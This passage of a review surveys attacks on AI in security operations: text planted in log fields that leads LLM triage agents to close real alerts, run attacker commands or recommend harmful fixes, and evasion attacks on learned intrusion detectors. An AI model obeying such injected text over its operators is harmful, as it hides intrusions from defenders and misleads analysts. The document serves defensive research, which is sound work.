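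Two designs from autumn 2026 allow for hostile logs from the start. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) assumes that the attacker controls at least one log source, and uses software to translate the model's advice into commands from an approved list. The tests in *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026) included 20 texts planted in log fields before the logs reached the SIEM. The first layer of defence, a fixed filter with no language model, stopped three of them and left the rest to later layers. So designers can include such tests in an early version, though the first defence they try may stop few of the attacks.

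### The reasons designers give

One reason designers give for setting adversarial attacks aside is convention. Cheng and colleagues say it is standard for detectors of this kind to trust the operating system and audit software, and Sun and colleagues assume untampered logs "in line with prior works". Both say others can supply protection through tamper-evident logging, which can reveal whether someone has altered a record.

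The convention is widespread. In *SoK*, Heinzl and Nissl (2026) checked 38 papers on detectors and investigation tools from the period when provenance graphs became common. In 28, the designers trusted the recorded evidence or the system that captured it, or put tampering out of scope. Of the seven papers on language-model investigation agents in the audit, the designers trusted the logs in four and excluded tampering in one. None of the 38 papers explained which of its conclusions would survive if someone deleted, delayed or forged records. None of the detectors used the guarantees of secure logging in its reasoning, and even secure logging can lose an event in the moment before the system commits it to the record.

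Heinzl and Nissl found that some earlier researchers who worked on linking related alerts were more careful, so designers did not simply inherit this trust from older systems. In 2006, for example, Wang and colleagues considered an attacker who injects false alerts or delays the steps of an attack.

The larger problem is that log integrity means only that nobody changed the record after the system wrote it. An intact log still contains whatever the attacker did or typed, such as the page name in the stranger's web request. Manivannan and Alharthi make this point about cloud services, which record file names and browser names chosen by outsiders. The designers of an agent that reads those names could correctly assume that the logs are intact and still have no protection against planted text. Pasquini and colleagues observe that earlier work on operations agents took telemetry to be trustworthy.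 This matters for the same reason, because in their attack the outsider only sends requests and the system itself writes the misleading record.

Designers also cite a lack of test data. Cheng and colleagues write that testing poisoning properly requires carefully made public datasets, which they considered beyond the scope of their work. They did train KAIROS on data that included one day of attacks, and it still detected attacks on another day, but they called this sort of test misleading because the attacks on the two days differed. They tested evasion with a dataset from other researchers. KAIROS detected the disguised attack, but they then found that the dataset contained only part of the original attack.

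In a related explanation, Heinzl and Nissl suggest that designers may say so little about late or missing records because most evaluations replay old recordings, in which such problems are easy to overlook. They say that their data do not show the cause. The lack of a benchmark explains why designers have no reliable failure rate to report, but they could still run a small test, as *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* did with 20 planted texts.

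Barbieri and colleagues set adversarial attacks aside for a different reason. They wanted to study only whether ordinary software could check an agent's request before anything happened. Of the 18 trials, 13 ended with a valid block that contained the attack, four with a report rejected for its wrong format, and one with a decision not to act. They accept that a planted log line could mislead an agent, but point out that the agent could still request only the actions on its approved list.

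This limits the damage but does not eliminate it. The only action in the trials was a network block, and blocking the wrong machine can cut off a legitimate service, as Ptacek and Newsham warned in 1998. Barbieri and colleagues also planned to require that the target of a block appear in the telemetry the agent had read. At the time of the trials, their software did not enforce this rule before acting, and they measured compliance only afterwards. Even if enforced, the rule would not stop an attacker who can make an innocent machine appear in the telemetry and look suspicious.

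Tsegai and colleagues present AIDA as support for analysts rather than a replacement, and *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* lists human review among the requirements for safe use. But *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) notes that a corrupted summary can mislead the analyst or delay the response even when the model cannot run commands. Pasquini and colleagues designed their attack so that the harmful fix would look common and valid to a human reviewer.

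Many alerts also never reach a reviewer, which is the purpose of automated triage. In its main test, AIDA sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts and closed the other 81.6%. Of the closed alerts, 99.3% were harmless in a test where nobody attacked the agent. Human review of escalated alerts does not protect against an attacker who gets the agent to close an alert.

### Postponing a threat or forgetting it

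Postponing work on a threat is reasonable if the team writes down which defenses are missing and decides when it has to return to the problem. Otherwise the first version may stay in use without them, and late fixes can be expensive.

Manivannan and Alharthi come closest to doing this. They specify a defence that separates the fields the cloud provider generates from those an outsider can write, limits the length of the outsider's text, and marks it as data before it reaches the model. Their prototype applies the separation only when it groups events into sessions. They acknowledge this in their description of the threat and make the rest of the defence a precondition for production use. Barbieri and colleagues name cleaning the evidence and signing agent packages as their next priorities, but do not tie either to a deadline or a stage of deployment. *CORTEX* briefly mentions prompt injection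 among its limitations and lists tests of robustness against attackers as future work.

The conditions that justify deferring adversarial attacks can also end without anyone noticing. Cheng and colleagues assume that no attacker is present when KAIROS first learns normal behaviour, which a team might be able to arrange at launch. When staff later install new software, KAIROS raises false alarms about it. In one test, retraining the model on one day's false alarms reduced the number of periods wrongly flagged two days later from two to none. However, Cheng and colleagues warn that retraining may break their original assumption, because nobody can guarantee that an attacker is absent from a live network. A team that retrains to reduce false alarms would need a plan for poisoning before the first update.

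## The case that language models reading logs make the threat practical

The obstacles that elShehaby and Matrawy listed all protect a detector that reads numbers. In 2026 several researchers argued that most of these obstacles disappear when a language model reads the logs, because the attacker's words then reach the model. *Poisoning the Watchtower* assumes a remote attacker who has no password, no access to the internal network and no way to edit the logs. The attacker knows that a language model will read the logs at some point, but doesn't know the model's instructions.

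Pasquini and colleagues cite two earlier studies on misleading automated defenders in which the attacker had already taken over part of the target and could tamper with its records. The attacker in their own paper can only use the public website or programming interface, as any visitor can.

### How a visitor's text reaches the model

In the earlier example, the server copied the stranger's page and browser names into a log record, which the SIEM stored. When an alert starts an agent or an analyst asks a question, software puts the relevant records into the same prompt as the security team's instructions, and any text planted in those records reaches the model.

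Every program that handles the text before it reaches the model works correctly. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "passive" prompt injection, because the text can sit in storage until somebody queries the model. A request can deliver its text even if a firewall blocks it, because the firewall logs blocked requests. SC Media reported in August 2026 that researchers from the security company Tenet had demonstrated this at DEF CON, a hacker conference.

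A language model receives its instructions and the log text as one sequence of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and predicts the next one. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares attacks that exploit this weakness with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending their command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. Putting tags around the log text or training the model to give priority to the developers' instructions makes an attack harder, but the tags are tokens too, and nothing guarantees that the model will treat the text inside them as data.

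Planted text can mislead a model without giving it instructions. *ALIBI* (2026) studies language models that examine suspicious programs, and hides a coherent story in the program's text. The story presents the program as a legitimate security tool and gives an innocent reason for each suspicious function. The model follows its instructions and still reaches the wrong conclusion. Pasquini and colleagues likewise plant a plausible explanation of a fault along with a harmful fix. A perfect barrier between instructions and data would therefore solve only part of the problem, because a model that follows no instructions in a log can still accept a false statement in it.

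An experienced analyst might wonder why a failed request contains advice on repairing the server. Pasquini and colleagues point out that there was no legitimate reason for such advice to appear in their logs, but an agent running on GPT-4o accepted it anyway.

### Which of the old obstacles remain

Evading a detector means finding a changed activity x′ such that f(φ(x′)) = benign, where φ turns traffic into numbers. An attacker who plants text can leave the activity x alone and add some text t. If L is the software that records and retrieves the activity, p is the team's instructions and g is the language model, the attacker wants

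g(p, L(x, t)) = "close the alert"

L now does the job that φ did before, but it copies much of the text as it stands.

This removes most of the difficulty with features, because the attacker does not have to work back from a set of numbers to real packets or deal with side effects on other numbers. The attacker only has to find actions that leave the text in a record. Pasquini and colleagues do this by causing errors, since applications usually log the input that caused an error. On a test social network, 120 requests produced 29 records containing the text. A real attacker would not know, or need to know, which requests had worked.

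The attacker can also keep the attack working much more easily. A server can usually ignore an odd browser name, so adding text there does not interfere with the intrusion. *Poisoning the Watchtower* notes that one request can carry both the attack and the text meant to hide it.

An attacker no longer needs to know the model, because they can write the attack in ordinary language and practise on any publicly available model. Knowing the model would still help, though. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April 2026 and found that the rate at which they ran the planted command ranged from 0% of trials (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B). An attacker who cannot tell which model reads the logs therefore has little idea how likely the attack is to work.

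Lack of feedback is still a problem for the attacker unless the agent takes an action whose effect is visible from outside, such as changing the version of software a server runs.

The attack also has new requirements: a language model must be reading the logs, and it must retrieve the record containing the planted text. Pasquini and colleagues had less success on a test shop than on the social network, mainly because the shop kept more records that outsiders could not influence. They also had to get the agent to start work, which they did by causing enough errors to set off an alert, whereas someone evading a detector wants to avoid alerts. Planted text does not affect the numerical detector, so that detector is as hard to evade as before.

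### Web pages, documents and forged logs

Planting text in logs combines two older attacks, log forging and indirect prompt injection through web pages and documents. *Log Injection*, a reference page from the web-security organisation OWASP, describes log forging as inserting false entries into a log through an application's input. Forged entries can hide an attacker's tracks or implicate someone else, and corrupted entries can make the log file unusable.

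| | What the attacker writes | What it is meant to fool | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page or document | Often the whole page | A language model that retrieves it | Treat the content as untrusted and limit what the model can do |
| Log forging | Characters or phrases that imitate a genuine entry | A program that reads logs, or a person | Clean the input and match log formats strictly |
| Planted log text | Part of one field in a genuine entry | A language model that reads the entry | Disputed |

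Researchers disagree about whether attackers can deliver text to a model more easily through logs than through web pages. *Poisoning the Watchtower* argues that delivery through logs takes no extra effort, because the defender records an attacker's traffic anyway, while text on a web page works only if someone later retrieves that page. Pasquini and colleagues think delivery is harder through logs. Someone who owns a web page controls all of it, but an outsider cannot change how an application writes its logs and has to discover which actions leave text in them. Both views can be right, because getting some text into a log is easier than controlling its length, its form and what surrounds it.

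A web assistant can also skip a page that looks suspicious, but a triage agent has to read suspicious records because they are the evidence in the case. Decoys make this worse, as Manivannan and Alharthi observe about their own design. A decoy storage area is meant to attract intruders, and an intruder who suspects a trap can create files there with names written for the defender's agent.

Outsiders could trigger automatic actions by forging log entries long before language models. Cid (2007), in *Log injection*, examined three free tools that read login records and blocked any address with too many failed logins. An outsider could make a tool block an address of their choice by supplying text that resembled a different log message. One tool could be made to block every address on the internet. Cid had written a competing tool, but the developers of two of the three accepted the findings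 and released fixes.

Cid's proposed fix for the third added one character to the pattern the tool searched for. Language models have no such pattern to correct. Pasquini and colleagues say strict formatting does not help much either, because their injected text stays inside its field and leaves the record's format intact.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program induced to use its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics, and the billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The compiler overwrote the billing records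 because it had permission to write there, even though the user did not.

Hardy could find no mistake in the code that wrote the output. It had been correct until the company gave the compiler extra permission. The compiler then had two sources of authority, the company's and the user's, and no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy's solution was for the user to pass the compiler a file together with the right to write to it. The user had no such right to the billing file, so the request would fail.

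A triage agent is in a similar position. The security team gives it the right to search records, close alerts and perhaps run commands, and it then reads text written by strangers. Karanjai and colleagues call the resulting weakness inherent. David C argues that developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable", so they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage. The tools investigators use after a break-in often run with elevated privileges, according to slides from Black Hat Asia 2026, which raise the question of what a successful attack on the AI reading the tools' output would do.

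David C recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. This rule works for an assistant that only sometimes reads a stranger's email. But a triage agent reads strangers' text in almost every case, and no stranger has the right to close an alert. If the rule were applied strictly, the agent could only advise, and people would still have to do much of the work it was supposed to save them.

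Hardy's solution has a similar gap. Although it can stop an agent from changing a server unrelated to the case, it cannot stop the agent from wrongly closing the alert it is handling, because the agent needs permission to close alerts.

### Misleading a verdict and triggering an action

Planted text can mislead an agent into closing a real alert, leaving the attack out of a summary or advising the team to do nothing. It can also make the agent take a harmful action, such as running a command, changing settings or blocking an innocent machine. *Poisoning the Watchtower* covers only misleading output and assumes that the model cannot run commands. A third kind of attack, included in Seymour's DEF CON 2026 poster *Poisoning the SOC*, prevents the agent from reaching any conclusion. A fourth, considered in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, aims to make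 the model repeat passwords or internal addresses from the logs in its reply.

An attacker can trigger an action only through an agent with permission to act, and the result is often visible. An agent with only ordinary triage permissions can still be misled into a wrong verdict, which may leave no visible sign. In the earlier example, an agent that correctly closes 1,000 false alerts a day could close one real alert in the same way. In *The Weight of Evidence*, another poster from the same conference, Wilson tested a triage agent by altering one piece of evidence at a time. Altering a single field could change the verdict while the agent's reasoning stayed coherent, so the wrong verdict looked like sound analysis. Wilson recommends monitoring wrongly closed alerts before anything else.

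Limiting what an agent can do is a good defence against harmful actions, but attackers may still be able to influence its choices and recommendations. Under the approved list in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation*, an attacker cannot write a command but may still influence which action the model picks and against which target. In Shah's tests, telling agents to report their findings without carrying out fixes cut the rate at which they ran planted commands to 1.9% or less for seven of the eight models, though Llama 3.3 70B still ran them in 30% of trials. Shah counted commands but did not score the reports, and an agent that runs nothing can still recommend the attacker's fix to a person who then carries it out.

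A human reviewer may find the recommendation convincing. Pasquini and colleagues noticed that their agents expanded the planted explanation with true details the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the server software. A reviewer who checked those details would find them correct.

### Replies to the argument

Telemetry's regular structure gives defenders an advantage that the operator of a web assistant lacks. Pasquini and colleagues argue that a team can list in advance the kinds of record its applications produce, find the fields that outsiders can write, and replace their contents with neutral labels before the model reads them. The same input always gets the same label, so the agent can still detect that one visitor caused 300 errors. This masking stopped every attack in their own tests. Defenders also know their applications better than an outsider does, so they are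 more likely to find every field that outsiders can write.

Masking outsiders' text assumes that the agent has little use for it. Pasquini and colleagues checked this assumption for faults in IT systems. They expect their attack to carry over to security operations, but the defence may carry over less well, because in security triage the text is often the evidence. The names of the pages an outsider requested show what they were looking for, and a database command typed into a form may be the only sign of an attack. A team could have conventional software inspect the raw text before masking it, but the language model would then depend on that software to recognise the attack.

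An attacker's text may also be altered before the model reads it. *Poisoning the Watchtower* used synthetic logs, and acknowledges that real systems cut, reformat and rearrange fields in ways that could help or hurt an attacker. On a test hotel-booking site, Pasquini and colleagues could get their text only into recorded web addresses, where the software replaced spaces and punctuation with codes. This caused some attacks to fail, though about four in five still worked on agents using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Seymour's project catalogues which fields are kept when logs enter a working SIEM, and tests whether text in each one reaches an agent and influences it. Short fields are not a dependable defence, since Karanjai and colleagues could split their text across several log entries and have the model put it together. Nobody designed these distortions for security, and they may disappear when a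 supplier improves its software.

The most promising reply is that newer models may resist these attacks. Blunt orders to ignore previous instructions already work poorly. *Poisoning the Watchtower* used a simulated analyst, built from earlier research, to predict that such orders would hide 92% of malicious records. In tests on GPT-4o mini, published in May 2026, they hid none, although false claims of authority worked much better. Pasquini and colleagues found GPT-4.1 somewhat harder to fool than GPT-4o. But more capable models are not always more resistant. In Shah's tests of two Anthropic models, the larger one, Claude Opus 4.6, ran planted commands in 8.8% of trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran none.

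Even Sonnet's result leaves some room for an attacker who can keep trying. No successes in 160 trials is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to 2.3%. At that rate, 30 independent attempts would give an attacker about an even chance of at least one success:

1 − (1 − 0.023)³⁰ ≈ 0.50

Real attempts are not independent, because a model that rejects a text once will probably reject it again. Shah also did not adapt the planted texts to each model's defences. Repeated attempts give the defender more chances to notice. David C expects attackers to need several tries to get their text right, and therefore advises teams to log and investigate an agent's failed actions. This would do less to expose attempts to distort a verdict, since those need not involve an action that could fail.

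## Do evasion attacks on learned detectors work on real traffic?

Text planted in a log has no effect on the numerical detector that raises the first alert, so an intruder who wants to avoid alerts altogether still has to evade that detector. Researchers have published hundreds of studies on such attacks, and in some the detection rate drops almost to zero. However, most of those results come from editing recorded data, so they may not hold for traffic an attacker could actually send.

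### How gradient evasion works

The best-known method comes from image recognition. Szegedy and colleagues discovered in 2013 that a tiny change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. Finding such changes was slow until Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) the following year:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

For an intrusion detector, x is the feature vector of a malicious flow and x′ is the altered vector. The loss L is the penalty for a wrong answer, and the gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss changes as each feature increases. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1, and ε sets how far each feature moves.

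Suppose the loss gradient for three features is (0.8, −0.1, 0.02) and ε is 0.1. The signs are (+1, −1, +1), so FGSM adds 0.1 to the first and third features and subtracts 0.1 from the second. Because the correct label is "malicious", raising the loss makes the detector more likely to classify the flow as benign. Training instead keeps the data fixed and adjusts the model to lower the loss.

Small changes add up when there are many features. A very simple detector might multiply each feature by a weight w and add up the results to get a score. FGSM can shift that score by

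ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With ε = 0.1 and weights of size 0.5, changing one feature shifts the score by 0.05, but changing 196 features shifts it by 9.8, because the attacker uses the gradient to make every change push the score the same way. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.7 in either direction. Neural networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave similarly enough for the same thing to happen.

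Two later methods, projected gradient descent (PGD) and the basic iterative method (BIM), take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. Another, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), changes only the few features that most affect the model's output.

Researchers test these methods in the laboratory under ideal conditions. They have the model, so they can calculate the exact gradient, and they can set the feature vector to any values they like. The detector has usually not been trained on such vectors.

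### Detection rates near zero

*A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection* (Merzouk, 2024) reports a typical feature-space study, first published as an article in 2022. The study used a neural network with two hidden layers, trained separately on each of three public datasets. The table gives the share of malicious flows that the network detected.

| Dataset | Year of recording | No attack | FGSM | JSMA |
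|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 1998 | 74.20% | 25.80% | 25.79% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 2015 | 88.01% | 11.99% | 11.99% |
| CIDDS-001 | 2017 | 99.52% | 0.47% | 0.47% |

Merzouk scaled every feature to between 0 and 1 and set ε at 0.1, so FGSM moved each feature by a tenth of its range. JSMA did the same damage by changing only about two features per flow.

In each dataset, the detection rates before and after FGSM add up to 100%, apart from rounding. The most likely explanation is that the attack reversed every verdict, so the network detected the malicious flows it had originally missed. This would also explain why three different methods gave almost identical results, for which Merzouk knew of no clear reason. If so, the 25.80% for NSL-KDD does not show resistance to the attack, because an attacker who left the already undetected flows alone would have reduced the rate to about zero.

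Merzouk then checked whether the altered vectors could describe real traffic. Every vector that FGSM produced failed all three checks:

- At least one value lay outside the range in the test data. One connection lasted −22 seconds, for example.
- A yes-or-no feature had some other value, such as 0.1.
- A flow belonged to more than one category at once, as if it used two different protocols.

Merzouk could have avoided some of these failures by adding a simple step to keep values within their permitted range. That step would not have corrected the value of 0.1 in a yes-or-no field or removed the extra protocol.

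JSMA did much better on these checks because it changed so little. On CIDDS-001, fewer than 1% of its vectors failed any of the three, and the detection rate still fell to 0.47%. So not all feature-space attacks produce obvious nonsense. However, Merzouk describes the checks as necessary but not sufficient. They test values one at a time, or within one category, and don't test whether the whole vector makes sense.

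### Vectors that describe no possible traffic

A vector might record 10 packets, 5,000 bytes in total and a mean of 300 bytes per packet. Each number is ordinary on its own, and the vector would pass all three checks. But 5,000 bytes in 10 packets is a mean of 500, so no flow can produce this vector. A gradient method could easily arrive at it by starting from a real flow's vector and lowering only the mean. The detector would still score it, because the calculation works on any numbers.

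Any two of these features determine the third. Real datasets contain many such dependencies, some less obvious. Merzouk gives the example of SSH, a service for logging in to remote computers, which does not make sense in a flow recorded as UDP. Writing down all of these rules would be a lot of work, and Merzouk suggests looking for them in the correlations between features.

To lower the mean, the attacker has to change the traffic itself. Nine extra packets of 60 bytes would give a flow of 19 packets and 5,540 bytes, with a mean of about 292. But they would also nearly double the packet count and probably change the duration, the packet rate and the spread of packet sizes. Changes in these side-effect features (η), described earlier, might cancel out the benefit of the lower mean.

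Other features describe the server's replies, such as the number and size of the packets it sent. As elShehaby and Matrawy pointed out, the attacker does not control these, though requesting a larger page, for example, may influence them somewhat. In Merzouk's tests, one attack method set the amount of data the server returned to minus 200 megabytes.

A security team could check each vector for contradictions, but the check would not stop outsiders, because real traffic always produces a consistent vector. The links between features reduce the number of changes an attacker can make, but one of the remaining changes may still evade the detector.

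### Which model holds up best?

In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (June 2026) compared three kinds of model using 1.2 million flows from a network of internet-connected devices, covering benign traffic and eleven types of attack. The models were a network the researchers call a CNN (convolutional neural network), an LSTM (a network designed for sequences), and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The table shows how often each model gave the correct label.

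| Model | No attack | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 99.1% | 95.5% | 85.4% | 28.7% |
| LSTM | 99.4% | 85.0% | 68.6% | 29.6% |
| Random forest | 99.98% | 26.8% | 26.9% | 28.0% |

The random forest did best on clean data, but its performance collapsed under the smallest attack. Because a random forest has no gradient, Raj and colleagues attacked it with vectors they had made to fool the CNN. They attribute the collapse to the forest's sharp thresholds, where a tiny change in one number can send a flow down a different branch of a tree. They recommend CNNs for working networks.

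There are several reasons to be careful with this advice. The "CNN" had six fully connected layers and no convolutional ones, so we can learn little about real CNNs from the test. The features also included an identifier for each flow and the time of the recording. If particular attacks took place at particular times, a model could partly learn to recognise them by their timestamps, and a small shift in those timestamps might then make a random forest misclassify them. Nobody tested this explanation, but the perfect-looking score on clean data makes it plausible.

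Accuracy is also a poor measure of evasion. Benign flows made up 26.9% of the test set, so a model that labelled everything benign would be about as accurate as the random forest was under attack. The researchers also altered benign flows, but an outsider normally could not alter other people's traffic.

Raj and colleagues worked only in feature space. They argue that an attacker could plausibly make changes this small, but they concede in their list of limitations that FGSM and PGD "will still result in broken network packet samples". The study supports the claim that high accuracy on clean data does not show that a detector can resist attack, but it does not establish which model would be hardest to evade on a real network.

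### Attacks that change the traffic itself

Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, examined what attackers could know about a detector and what they could change. They found that few papers made realistic assumptions, though the newest were more realistic. They also warned that unrealistic studies could lead defenders to spend money on the wrong problems or to conclude that no learned detector is reliable.

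One response was to alter packets rather than feature vectors. In 2021 Han and colleagues added bytes to packets in recorded network traffic. The changes carried through to the features, which guarantees that the feature values agree with each other. Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2026), in *What is the Problem Space?*, accept that such attacks produce valid vectors and have evaded detectors, but doubt that real attackers work this way. Someone who controls an ordinary computer may be unable to add an exact number of bytes to a chosen packet, especially if the traffic is encrypted. The packets that reach the router may also differ from those that left the computer. To reliably control what the detector receives, an attacker would need access to the router or the detector itself.

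In *Adv-Bot* (2023), Debicha and colleagues assumed a less informed attacker, who controls infected machines inside the target network but knows nothing about the detector's design. The attacker collects traffic, trains substitute models on it, and looks for changes that fool them. The attacker changes only a flow's duration and its number of packets and bytes, which the infected machines can control directly.

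The main problem, as elShehaby and Matrawy pointed out, is that this attacker has half of the target's training data. An infected machine could record some traffic, but not such a large sample with labels saying which flows were malicious. This seems serious, because a substitute trained on half of the same data will probably resemble the real detector far more than one trained on a few days of traffic from a single machine. A useful follow-up would reduce the shared data step by step and measure how quickly the attack stops working.

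*Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) describes an attack that needs no training data. The attacker gradually varies the traffic and watches for indirect signs of the detector's behaviour, such as response times, processor use and lost packets. Outsiders can measure response times, but they normally cannot see the detector's processor use. Even response times may not help if the detector works on a copy of the traffic, as in the earlier example, because its workload then need not delay the server. The approach seems better suited to detectors that sit in the path of the traffic.

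*When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift* (Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi, 2024) features the least informed attacker. Concept drift is the gradual change in network activity that makes a trained detector outdated. The researchers took several years of traffic from an organisation with more than 300 computers and padded malicious packets without knowledge of the detector or feedback from it. They tested 48 detectors in two case studies, one covering eight days and the other four years.

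The padding lowered the detection rate in the drift scenarios overall, but in some cases it helped the defender. This is roughly what one would expect from changes made without a gradient. In the simple model above, random changes shifted the score by about 0.7, compared with 9.8 for FGSM, and could move it either way. Padding isn't quite random, since it can only make packets larger, but the attacker still doesn't know whether larger packets look more or less suspicious. An attacker with many infected machines might accept the risk of making some easier to detect, but one who has spent months getting access to a single machine probably would not.

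### A one-character change

Verkerken and colleagues argue that attackers would more naturally change the commands they run on their own computers. They reviewed 316 papers and found that earlier research had overlooked this option. Even studies that went beyond feature vectors had mostly edited packets or flow records that others had already collected.

They define a "host-space perturbation" for an attacker who controls some computers H and wants to reach a goal G through a series of operations O. The perturbation is any other series of operations O′ that reaches the same goal from the same computers. It can be large, and it may or may not evade the detector. In the notation used earlier, it is one way of finding a feasible change in F(x). The features are always consistent because the attacker's computer generates the packets in the ordinary way. The attack's functionality therefore depends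 only on whether the new commands still achieve the goal.

In their main test, published in May 2026, Verkerken and colleagues tried to guess passwords for the SSH login service. The detectors found every flow produced by one version of the attack command, but none after a single character in the command was changed. This happened on standard datasets and on a real network. The attacker did not need to calculate a gradient, build a substitute model or know which features the detectors used.

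The result is striking, but it does not show that any small change will evade any detector, because the researchers chose a setting that greatly affected the traffic. They extended the work to other attacks, models and networks, but the headline figures come from one tool and one setting. It may also be better to call this a failure to generalise, since the detectors had learned what one version of the attack looked like and the new version was too different for them to recognise. Adding examples of the new version to the training data might well fix that failure. The server would presumably also have recorded the failed logins in both cases, so a simple rule that counts them might have detected the attack.

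For a defender, though, the result is the same whether the attacker meant to fool a model or just picked a different setting. In 2002, Wagner and Soto similarly evaded a host detector by replacing part of an attack with a different harmful action.

Feature-space tests allow impossible vectors, which can make a detector look worse than it is. But they also limit each feature to a small change, while a small change to a command can alter the features enormously, so a detector could pass a feature-space test and still miss an ordinary variation of an attack. In the tests by Raj and colleagues, detectors continued to recognise password guessing better than any other type of attack. The two studies used different data and models, so their results don't contradict each other, but good performance on altered vectors did not guarantee that a detector would recognise altered commands.

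Verkerken and colleagues left out host detectors that use provenance graphs, such as KAIROS. Goyal and colleagues studied this type of detector in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (2023). They surrounded attacks with activity typical of harmless programs and could consistently evade several detectors on public datasets without changing the attack itself. An intruder who already controls a machine can produce this activity directly, and so avoids the difficult step of turning desired feature values back into real packets. The intruder still needs some idea of what is normal on that machine. Two later detectors discussed above, KAIROS and *ProvAgent*, withstood tests based on other researchers' attack data or code, but neither test involved an attacker who redesigned the disguise for the new detector.

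### Does retraining stop evasion?

Networks change, so many teams will retrain their detectors anyway. elShehaby and Matrawy tested whether retraining also makes an attacker's knowledge useless. They built three detectors: a simple neural network, a CNN and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates benign from malicious flows with a flat boundary. The data came from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset divided by day.

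The attacker in this test had white-box access on one day, day n, and used it to calculate FGSM, PGD and BIM attacks. The researchers retrained the detectors each day on a random sample from that day and all earlier days. The new training data contained no adversarial examples. They then attacked the retrained models using the old gradients. The PGD results below list overall accuracy, then the share of malicious flows detected.

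| Model | Before attack | Day n | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 99.7% / 100% | 75.0% / 50.1% | 94.6% / 89.6% | 92.9% / 86.1% |
| CNN | 99.7% / 100% | 58.4% / 92.0% | 93.0% / 96.9% | 97.1% / 98.2% |
| SVM | 99.8% / 100% | 15.0% / 0% | 99.8% / 100% | 99.8% / 100% |

All three models recovered to more than 90% accuracy after one retraining, under all three types of attack. But the simple neural network still missed 10% to 14% of malicious flows under PGD, compared with almost none before the attack. It also did slightly worse after the second retraining than after the first.

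On day n, the CNN still detected 92.0% of malicious flows. Its accuracy fell mainly because it raised false alarms on about three-quarters of the benign flows, which elShehaby and Matrawy had also altered. Under FGSM it detected 99.5%, so that attack barely evaded it. An outside attacker could not normally alter other people's benign traffic, so much of the CNN's apparent recovery has little to do with evasion.

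The SVM's complete recovery is the most surprising result. Because it is linear, the earlier formula applies to it. An old FGSM attack still pushes each feature in the direction that suited the old weights. If all weights have the same size and a share q of them keep the same sign after retraining, the attack keeps this fraction of its effect:

2q − 1

If 90% of the signs stay the same, the attack is still 80% as strong. It loses nearly all of its effect only if about half of the signs change. This is a simplification, but it suggests that retraining changed the SVM a great deal in one day. One possible reason is that the dataset's creators staged different attacks on different days, so each new day gave the detector a partly new task. On a network where traffic changes little from day to day, daily retraining might change the model less and leave old attacks more effective.

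elShehaby and Matrawy deliberately combined a very knowledgeable attacker with a very basic form of retraining. They reason that if this protects against a white-box attacker, it should also hinder a more realistic one. The weak point is that their attacker is powerful on day n and then does nothing to keep up. They expect that an attacker would find it hard to get fresh gradients every day, which is reasonable for an outsider. But someone who practises on a substitute model could retrain it on recent traffic too, and the test did not include such an attacker.

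The test also took place entirely in feature space, so it does not show how retraining affects attacks on real packets. elShehaby and Matrawy expect retraining to make little difference to blind changes, which do not use gradients. The same is probably true of a changed command. Retraining would help if the new data included correctly labelled examples of the variation, but somebody would have to notice the missed attack first. If the team took labels from the detector's verdicts, the missed flows would enter the next training set labelled as benign. Attackers could exploit this to poison the data.

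Retraining hinders only one kind of evasion attack, so it would be a mistake to rely on it as a general defence. In that kind, the attacker learns the model's gradients and needs a day or more to act on them. It is also the kind that outsiders are least likely to be able to carry out.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Merzouk concludes that tests on recorded data cannot prove a detector vulnerable, and calls for a complete attack on a real network. Verkerken and colleagues come closest to this, but they do not compare simple changes with gradient methods or show what happens when attackers and defenders keep responding to each other.

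A fuller experiment would need an organisation willing to let a hired team attack its network. The detector would run in its normal configuration, with a false-alarm rate that its analysts could live with. The attackers would have only an outsider's access or one infected computer, and would know nothing about the model. They would carry out the same set of attacks in four ways:

- with no attempt at disguise
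- with random changes to the traffic
- with different commands chosen by an experienced attacker
- with changes calculated on a substitute model, trained only on traffic the attackers could collect themselves

The main measure should be the share of attempts that reach their goal without raising an alert. An attempt that evades the detector but no longer does harm would count as a failure. The organisation would run two copies of the detector on the same traffic, one retrained daily and one left unchanged. The attackers could revise their methods throughout. They would also record how many hours each approach took.

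The experiment would have to be fairly large. If none of 300 independent attempts succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level:

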